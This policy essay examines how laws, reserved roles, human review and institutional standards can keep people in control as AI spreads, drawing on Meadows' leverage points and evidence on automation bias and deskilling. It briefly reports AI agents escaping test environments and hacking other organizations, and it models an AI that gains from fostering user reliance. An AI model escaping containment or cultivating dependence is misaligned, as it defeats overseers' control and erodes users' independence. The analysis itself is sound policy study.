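A disclosure law might make an insurer report how many of its AI's mistakes its staff can catch, but the insurer could still dismiss the staff. A law that allows only a person to refuse a claim would stop the insurer from replacing all of its staff with AI. This law is a rule, which is level 5 on Meadows' list. If it also requires the person to spend at least five minutes on each refusal, the five minutes is a parameter within the rule. Raising the minimum to six minutes would hardly matter, but cutting it to two seconds would make the rule useless. Level 4 is a society's power to change its own structure, for example by creating an agency that can write rules for insurers.

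Meadows was inconsistent about where power over the rules belongs in her list of leverage points. In the 1999 essay's account of her flip chart, it is a separate item just above the rules. In the 1997 article that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, self-organization is just above the rules, and she discusses power over the rules as part of the item on rules. Self-organization is different from power over the rules, since a dictator has complete power over the rules but dictatorships are often bad at inventing new institutions.

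### Laws that keep people in charge

Governments have already passed laws that require human review, reserve decisions for people or deny AI legal personhood.

| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, with exceptions for consent, contracts and other laws | Applied since 2018 |
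| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output of a high-risk system, and to stop it | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Utah House Bill 249 | Government bodies may not grant or recognize legal personhood in AI | In force since 2024 |

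Under the EU's AI Act as amended in 2026, if an organization uses AI to identify people from a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). But lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum, where someone can lose their freedom because of a mistake.

Lawmakers postponed Article 14 partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. A European Parliament press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the amendments as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and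 that the amendments only bought time.

The word "solely" in the older regulation leaves a gap. If an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the insurer can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

### How well people review algorithms

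Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt, because a human reviewer makes the algorithms look safe and can take the blame when they fail.

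Experiments support the first point. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong.

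Reviewers in real offices have done little better. Polish job centers used a computer to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they got, and clerks changed fewer than one result in a hundred. In Michigan, a state review of an unemployment agency's fraud system found that 85 percent of the accusations the system made by itself were wrong. In another group of cases, in which staff had taken some part, 44 percent were wrong. If the two groups were similar, human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it far too high.

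People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studied Kentucky judges who could override a recommendation to release defendants without bail. The judges did this more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Such mistakes matter more as AI improves. Suppose an AI system gets a share e of claims wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors but wrongly overturn a share f of its correct decisions. Then

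errors after review = e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

If reviewers catch half the errors and overturn 1 percent of correct decisions, review cuts an error rate of 10 percent to about 6 percent. It makes almost no difference to an error rate of 2 percent, and it raises an error rate of 0.5 percent to about 1.2 percent. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. Combining people with AI tended to improve results where people alone did better than AI alone, and to worsen them where AI alone did better.

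### What makes review better

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Their own information from the call and county records gave them some basis for doubting the score.

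Reviewers also do better if they have to think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

None of this helps a reviewer who has no time. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green's observation that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

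The AI Act only partly deals with this. It requires a system's supplier to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause overreliance. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer handles in an hour. The Act separately requires employers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, but it doesn't limit their caseload.

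Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win approval in a democratic review before starting. This seems a better rule than a general duty to keep a human involved, because it would have exposed the one-second reviews in advance. The process would be slow, though, and the agency would need new evidence each time the system changed.

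A defender of human review can also reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. People can persuade a human official, shame one or vote out the official's boss. Someone who values that influence might accept a slightly higher error rate, but they should admit that the extra errors will sometimes harm a patient or claimant.

### Reserved roles and limits on ownership

Reserving a role for people preserves more human influence than human review does, because the institution still depends on the people who fill that role. Juries are an old example. Professional judges could decide criminal cases faster, but many countries use juries so that the state can't convict anyone without the agreement of ordinary citizens. This protection is limited, since about 98 percent of American federal convictions now come from guilty pleas rather than trials.

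In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though therapists can still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Opponents of such laws suspect professionals of protecting their own incomes. They have some evidence, since research cited in a 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent. Reserving a role for humans is easier to defend if the role involves power over other people, such as refusing them medical care, than if doing so mainly protects a job.

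Limits on ownership address a different danger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, leaving no person entitled to their earnings. Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also stop it from owning property or running a company.

A ban on personhood may not be enough. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way around one in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Someone sets up a company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and resigns as the company's only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for some months. But a human owner who always followed the program's advice would lawfully achieve much the same thing.

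In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) oppose such bans for another reason. They argue that AI systems with their own goals would have less incentive to fight people if they could own property and make enforceable contracts. These rights may reduce the danger of a sudden takeover, but they would also let AI accumulate wealth, which is one way people could gradually lose influence. As a protection against gradual disempowerment, a ban on AI ownership looks sensible but minor, because companies owned entirely by humans can replace their workers with AI just as quickly.

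### Whether competition defeats these rules

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. If so, a rule that requires giving up something valuable will last only if nearly everyone adopts it.

The pressure is stronger when oversight costs more relative to the whole product. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on a $2,000 insurance claim, the review costs $15, or 0.75 percent of the claim. Customers would hardly notice that cost, even if AI could do the same work for a cent. But a trading firm that waited 15 minutes for a review before each trade would soon be out of business.

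American limits on interest rates show how competition can defeat a rule. Minnesota capped credit card interest at 12 percent, but a Nebraska bank charged its Minnesota customers up to 18 percent. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law let a national bank charge the rates its home state allowed. South Dakota then abolished its cap, Citibank moved its card business there, and other states loosened their own laws to keep their banks. Most states had once had caps, but a single state could undo them once banks could charge their home state's rates elsewhere.

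Countries have largely kept to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a factory that moved to escape the rules would lose most of its customers. Every country eventually joined, and the world phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals. When some factories in eastern China apparently cheated in the 2010s, scientists detected a banned gas in the atmosphere, and emissions soon fell again.

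The treaty had an easier task than AI rules would have. Industry found affordable substitutes, whereas replacing an AI decision often means paying more for a human one. Violations of the treaty could also be detected from another continent by measuring the gas released, but a fake human review can't be detected that way. Still, the two cases suggest that it matters whether a rule applies based on where the customer is or where the company is. A law that covers every insurer selling policies in a country can survive looser rules abroad, at least until competition from cheaper foreign companies leaves the whole country relatively poorer.

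### Who can write and enforce the rules

The Next Web notes that the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

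The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail. Its first serious test involves AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

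The law exempts research, and whoever decides how far that exemption extends will change the law's effect without amending its text. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. If it does, a company could accidentally let a dangerous system loose on the internet and answer to the Commission only after releasing it as a product.

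In the United States, the main dispute is over whether states may write AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so a lasting change would need Congress or the courts. Much of the AI industry's election spending in 2026 supported a national rulebook.

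Supporters of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules and that California shouldn't set policy for everyone. They have a point about cost, particularly for small companies. But it matters whether the federal law sets a minimum or a maximum. The federal minimum wage lets states go higher, so they can still experiment. The interest-rate ruling effectively prevented any state from being stricter than the most permissive one. A federal minimum for AI would reduce the pressure on states to compete by weakening their rules. Preemption without strong federal rules would remove the states' power without replacing it.

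Companies also have rules about who can write their rules. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes how Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers almost no control. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders can keep this power even if they give away their wealth. It ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

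This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might object to an expensive safety measure, but it doesn't stop customers from leaving for a cheaper rival. It also leaves control with a handful of people whom the public did not choose and can't remove.

Formal control can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal power was not enough because the company could not run without its staff. If AI did most of the staff's work, a future board or group of founders would have much less to fear from employees threatening to leave, whether its decisions were good or bad.

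### Inventing new institutions

People can also respond to AI by inventing new institutions, a case of what Meadows called self-organization. The Living Library's *Collective Governance for AI* summarizes a report that uses her idea of places to intervene. The report examines where, at each layer of AI technology, the people affected could gain a say, through anything from a union to votes for board members.

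A citizens' assembly is one such invention. Organizers choose people at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and education so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts, discuss the issue for several days and make recommendations. Their influence depends on governments listening to them rather than on anyone needing their labor, so it would not automatically shrink as AI took over jobs.

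Governments have listened to some assemblies on AI. In 2019 two British juries of 18 people considered when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The data protection regulator, which had helped organize the juries, drew on their views in its guidance the next year. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 randomly selected people about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. However, the ministry already wanted to act, and few voters would oppose action against fraud.

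A citizens' assembly can meet too late to influence much. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI, but negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act in December 2023.

Research on public participation more generally suggests that governments adopt the recommendations they like. Font and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish towns. Local governments were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy. This is discouraging for public participation in AI policy, because a proposal to slow automation or reserve work for people would probably be expensive and challenge existing policy.

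The German-speaking part of Belgium has tried to make citizens' recommendations harder to ignore. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent citizens' council, which chooses topics for new assemblies. Politicians have to discuss each assembly's recommendations with its members and give reasons for any they reject. Parliament could still abolish the council with an ordinary vote.

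## How standards for human control can erode

A rule that keeps people in charge can weaken even if nobody votes to repeal it. Suppose an insurer decides that a reviewer should spend 20 minutes on every claim its AI proposes to refuse. In a busy year reviewers spend only 18 minutes, nobody complains, and managers plan the next year around 18 without anyone having decided that this is enough.

In this pattern, called eroding goals, people lower a standard to match poor performance, which closes the gap that would have prompted them to improve. They could also close the gap by improving performance, but that takes time and money, while lowering the standard works at once. The lower standard then calls for less effort, so performance can fall further and pull the standard down again. In a 1991 newspaper column, Meadows called this "drift to low performance" and wrote that her own jogging target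 had slipped from six miles to four, then two, then none. *Drifting Goals* (2016), an explainer from the modeling software maker isee systems, traces the formal description to Peter Senge's 1990 management book *The Fifth Discipline*.

Standards can also fall because the people who remember the old ones leave. In a 1995 paper, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks could shrink for a century while each generation noticed only its own part of the loss. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

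*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive changes in nature. In 55 of the 64 comparisons with a clear direction, older people had a higher baseline for what counts as normal. The review did not measure how large the differences were, and some researchers who found no age difference may never have published. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Still, the pattern appeared in both rich and poor countries, so a claims reviewer who joins in 2035 and has never seen a colleague overrule the software could plausibly come to see that as normal.

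### Telling erosion from a change of mind

Lowering a standard can be sensible. If a good trial shows that an insurer's AI makes fewer mistakes than its human reviewers, shorter reviews may be an informed choice. According to The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, "the key challenge" is telling legitimate adjustments from eroding goals. Some people accept a lower standard out of resignation. They still want the old one but see no point in fighting for it.

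Three questions would help to separate these cases:

1. What would be good enough? A resigned person still names the old standard.
2. Why is less than the old standard enough? Someone who has changed their mind can point to something they learned. Someone whose standard has eroded will probably describe what everyone does now.
3. After seeing what the old standard achieved and cost, would you want it back? Someone who had lost track of it may well say yes.

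People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so it is safer for an organization to check by date whether the evidence came before the standard fell. Memory is also unreliable. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* notes that people can misjudge changes they lived through and unconsciously lose their knowledge of them.

Good records can remind people how much control they used to have, but people who remember and have resigned themselves to the loss need some way to get it back.

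### Ten years of small shortfalls

Suppose the insurer's reviewers fall 10 percent short of the current standard every year, and managers then reset the standard to what reviewers achieved.

| Year | Standard | Actual review time | Below current standard | Below original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 18 minutes | 16.2 minutes | 10 percent | 19 percent |
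| 5 | 13.1 minutes | 11.8 minutes | 10 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 | 7.7 minutes | 7 minutes | 10 percent | 65 percent |

Suppose practice falls 10 percent short of the standard for human control each year, and managers then reset the standard to match practice. After ten resets, the standard is about 35 percent of the original (0.9¹⁰), although no annual report showed a shortfall of more than 10 percent. If managers moved the standard only halfway towards practice each year, it would still fall to about 60 percent of the original after ten years.

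If the insurer had fixed the standard at 20 minutes, reviewers who always fell a tenth short would still be spending 18 minutes in year 10. A growing workload might push review times down anyway, but the reported shortfall would then grow each year. An alarm set at 25 percent would go off in year 3, whereas with the sliding standard it would never go off.

A lowered standard can be hard to raise again because other people adjust to it. In a simulation by isee systems, a company cut its price to meet unrealistic sales targets. Customers came to expect the lower price, and the discount stopped speeding up sales. An insurer's customers might likewise get used to AI answering in seconds and resent waiting for a person.

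### Whether AI lowers what people expect of themselves

*Who's in Charge?* gives the broadest picture of how people hand personal judgments to AI. Its authors, two of whom helped write the original argument for gradual disempowerment, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions. For example, some people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answer unchanged. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

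Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Counting moderate cases too, the researchers flagged about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether behavior had changed or a different group of people was leaving ratings.

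Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the AI's words or moral judgments against their own values, often with regret, but above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This fits eroding goals, since people who notice no gap between their standards and their situation have no reason to complain. However, the study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone came to expect less of themselves.

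*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on 1,222 people. One group could ask an AI for help with a series of problems, but lost access to it without warning for the last three. The other group worked alone throughout.

| Last three problems | Solved: AI group | Solved: worked alone | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: worked alone |
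|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57 percent | 74 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| Fractions, improved design | 71 percent | 77 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| Reading | 76 percent | 89 percent | 8 percent | 1 percent |

In the first experiment, weaker participants could use the AI to pass the entry requirement, which probably exaggerated the gap. The second experiment prevented this with a test beforehand, and the difference in skipping became small enough that it could have been due to chance. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

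Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people start to feel that working alone takes unreasonably long. That would be an erosion of their standard for effort, but the study didn't test this explanation. It tested people immediately after about ten minutes of AI use, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiments are good evidence of a short-term effect but weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

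People can lose confidence in their own ability without lowering their standards. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), an interview study of programming students, one student expected to fail the class without AI but also studied more than seemed necessary, to be sure of knowing the material without it.

The evidence on whether professionals lose skill when they use AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors do. In that study, 19 experienced Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI during the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI during the three months after. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall.

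*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use and found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a sizable polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 percent, so the two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian doctors' results went to a national quality registry, which may have helped keep their standards up.

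### When lost skill stays lost

In the skill equation from *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, human capacity recovers whenever people delegate less. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a case where it doesn't. Let z be people's capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and s how much they explore, by diagnosing problems and testing ideas themselves. With the paper's illustrative numbers,

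dz/dt = 4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity people build by exploring, and the second is the capacity they lose through routine work. AI use, a, replaces exploring, so s = 0.85 − 0.6a. The important assumption is that the first term uses the square of capacity. When capacity is low, halving it cuts what the same practice can rebuild to roughly a quarter, because mentors and good routines have disappeared too.

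Without AI, capacity settles at 0.95. At half of maximum AI use, it settles at 0.71. Once AI use passes 0.58, capacity has no stable level above zero and keeps falling. Giving up AI then lets capacity recover only if it is still above about 0.05.

With these numbers, people would have to lose about 95 percent of their capacity before the damage became permanent. The threshold would be higher, about 0.21, if s had been only 0.6 before AI arrived. Nobody has measured these quantities.

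The square is doubtful for individuals, because psychologists have known since the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. It is more plausible for an organization whose last experienced reviewer has retired. AI could also increase exploring, for instance by asking people for their own diagnosis before showing its answer. In that case, the model predicts a gain in capacity.

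*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a slower danger, the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to check difficult work by doing years of routine work. If AI takes over the routine work, companies save money now but have fewer people who can check the AI later.

Suppose an insurer has 100 senior reviewers, each of whom trains for 10 years and then works as a reviewer for 25. Four retire every year and four trainees replace them. If the insurer stops hiring trainees, the number of reviewers stays at 100 for 10 years because earlier trainees are still finishing, so nothing seems wrong. Then it falls by four a year. Suppose managers notice in year 15, when 80 reviewers are left, and start hiring trainees again. The first of them won't be ready until year 25, when only 40 reviewers are left.

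The example assumes that routine work is the only way to learn and that the insurer will still need human reviewers. There are early signs of the first step. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Other economists think higher interest rates and earlier overhiring explain part of the decline.

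### What the public would leave to AI

Few surveys have repeated the same question over several years to track which decisions people would leave to AI. Driving is an exception, because the American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers about self-driving cars. The Pew Research Center asks Americans a broader question about AI in daily life.

| Share of respondents | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
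|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 54 percent | 68 percent | 61 percent |
| Would trust a self-driving car (AAA) | 14 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37 percent | 52 percent | 50 percent |

Fear and concern about AI were both higher among Americans in 2025 than in 2021, and in November 2026 voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could. They should have fallen steadily if Americans were simply getting used to AI, so this is strong evidence that the public is not already coming to accept less human control without noticing.

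It is weaker evidence about what happens inside institutions, because voters can't see a review shrink from 20 minutes to 7 the way they can see a data center. People also use technology that worries them. According to Pew, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025, while concern hardly changed. Some of those users may be resigned to AI, and others may want it only for some tasks.

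Today's opponents remember life before AI, so a shift between generations would not show up yet. Pollsters could detect one by asking people of different ages how often a person should check an AI's decision, and repeating the question every few years.

### Keeping a standard in place

Meadows's remedy was to "hold goals absolute." People should not adjust their expectations to disappointing results, and if they adjust them at all, they should go by their best performance. Setting a fixed standard is easy, but it should be done before performance declines. In 2012, British conservation advisers set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years, and so ignored two centuries of decline. An insurer would make the same mistake if it waited to set its standard until its staff had relied on AI for a decade, so it should record now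 how well they work without AI.

A fixed number can also stop serving its purpose. If AI improves, 20 minutes per claim may become a waste of time. It would be better to set a target for the result the time is meant to secure, such as catching 80 percent of deliberately planted errors. Managers could lower the target only after publishing their evidence, so that any change would be deliberate.

Outsiders can help because they don't face the same daily pressure to accept lower standards. The Systems Thinker's *Keeping Performance up to Speed* recommends periodic check-ups with objective measures, which can reveal a decline that insiders miss. But outsiders can lower their standards too. Meadows wrote her column after someone proposed a national standard for closing polluted beaches, which would have made the warnings uniform without cleaning the water.

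Regular unaided practice protects the skill itself. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that autopilots were eroding pilots' skills. But practice reduces output. If AI lets staff handle five times as many claims, working unaided one day in ten lowers their output by 8 percent. A company under pressure from rivals might drop such days unless regulators required them of every company. Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice with AI, which could also replace some of the missing junior work. Simulations might show trainees more rare cases than an ordinary job does, but someone would have to test whether they teach the same judgment.

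It isn't always obvious which skills need protecting. *Who's in Charge?* uses navigating by the stars as an example of a skill people can lose to GPS without being disempowered. The US Naval Academy dropped it from its required courses in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam GPS.

Practice may do less to reduce people's reliance on advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the share of behavior that follows an AI's advice, ε, as growing with use and fading with disuse:

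next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Suppose each week of AI use closes 10 percent of the remaining gap to full reliance, while 5 percent of existing reliance fades every week. If people use AI every week, reliance settles at 67 percent. If they spend every fifth week without AI, it still settles into a range between 60 and 63 percent.

Companies could also give AI less reason to encourage people to rely on it. In Oberman's model, an AI rewarded for approval in each exchange gains from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the AI gains from this in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it can't undo decisions the AI has already influenced.

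Unaided practice seems the best of these remedies to start with, despite its cost. An insurer that scores its staff's work on days when they don't use AI also gets the record it needs to set a fixed standard and let outsiders check it.

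## Changing goals and paradigms

An insurer whose main goal is to cut costs will keep looking for ways around a fixed standard for human review. It can count a glance as a review, or classify most refusals as something the standard doesn't cover. Meadows ranked goals at level 3 and paradigms at level 2 because she thought a system's actual goals would keep reshaping its rules and numbers.

### Goals show in behavior

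*Thinking in Systems* advises readers to infer a system's goal from what it does rather than from what people in it say. By this test, a government that praises clean rivers but spends almost nothing on them doesn't have clean rivers as a goal. A system can also have a goal that nobody in it intends. Every captain in a fishing fleet may want only a good catch, while the fleet as a whole behaves as if its goal were to empty the sea of fish.

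Behavior reveals the most about a system's goals when two of them conflict. An insurer shows whether it values its reviewers' judgment more than profit when keeping them means losing money. Training them in a profitable year doesn't show this, because the two aims don't conflict.

It is easy to confuse a goal with the paradigm behind it, which is the assumption that makes the goal seem sensible. A company might aim to grow every year, for example, because its leaders believe that companies that stop growing die.

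### What kind of thing the AI race is

Winning the AI race is a stated aim of the US government, which called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

It is less clear that winning is the government's overriding goal. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that China could still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under license. When Trump first allowed these sales in December 2025, the government was to receive 25 percent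 of the revenue. A government that put winning first would probably not let its rival buy such chips. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, which would make them part of the race. These decisions fit a government that wants to win but also wants export income and tolerable relations with China.

"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that AI development is a race with a finish and that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Amodei, whose call for slower development Trump was playing down, opposes a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Trump and Amodei disagree about how fast to develop AI but share part of this assumption, so a government could adopt Amodei's policy without giving up the paradigm.

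A simple example shows why it matters which belief changes. Suppose two governments can each race or hold back, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Holding back is worth 4p on average, where p is the chance that the rival also holds back, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one half. Two governments with these values might race only because each expects the other to, and reassurance could stop them.

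Now suppose the government thinks that racing while its rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 4p + 1, which is always more than 4p, so reassurance about the rival won't change the government's choice. Someone would have to convince the government that the prize is smaller, or penalize racing, for instance through a treaty that both sides can verify. Trump's phrase is about the prize, so promises from Beijing about what it will do don't address it.

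### Three premises and their objections

Meadows' case for working at this depth depends on three premises:

1. Paradigms produce goals and rules.
2. Paradigms can change quickly.
3. People can change them on purpose.

Marxists and many economists would object to the claim that paradigms produce goals, arguing that material interests produce the paradigms. For example, an AI company that would profit from light regulation has an incentive to believe that AI development is a race and that regulation could lead to losing it. Interests and ideas usually favor the same actions, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. The best evidence would come from comparing people who have similar interests but different ideas to see whether they act differently.

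Meadows based her view of how fast paradigms can change on the fact that one person can see the world differently in an instant. She took the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes scientists working within a shared framework until findings it can't explain pile up. But Kuhn also quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, researchers who had never worked with these scientists published about 8 percent more in those fields. If prominent people can hold newcomers back even in science, where everyone can examine the same experiments, a society's assumptions about growth or competition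 will probably change slowly too.

Meadows, crediting Kuhn, also advised people who want to change a paradigm to keep pointing out the old one's failures, speak with assurance from the new one, get people who hold the new one into positions of visibility and power, and not waste time on reactionaries. This advice is hard to evaluate because people remember the campaigns that worked. Many forgotten groups must have followed it too, and any assessment has to count their failures.

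### How Britain changed its economic goals

In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) studied British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 and distinguished three kinds of change, which he called first, second and third order.

| What changes | British example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings (first order) | Taxes and interest rates, adjusted every year | Moving a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations |
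| Instruments (second order) | Capping departments' spending in pounds instead of planning it by volume | Replacing a compute threshold with limits tied to how well developers can monitor their models |
| Goals, together with settings and instruments (third order) | Low inflation replaced low unemployment as the main aim | Ranking people's influence above the speed of development |

Officials made most of the first two kinds of change themselves, with little outside pressure, and these changes did not add up to a change of goals. A new instrument could also fail because the old goals remained. In 1971 the Bank of England stopped limiting bank lending directly and planned to control it with interest rates. The prime minister, Edward Heath, was pressing for all-out growth and balked at the necessary rate increases. The money supply rose by 60 percent in 1972 and 1973, and the government brought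 back direct limits.

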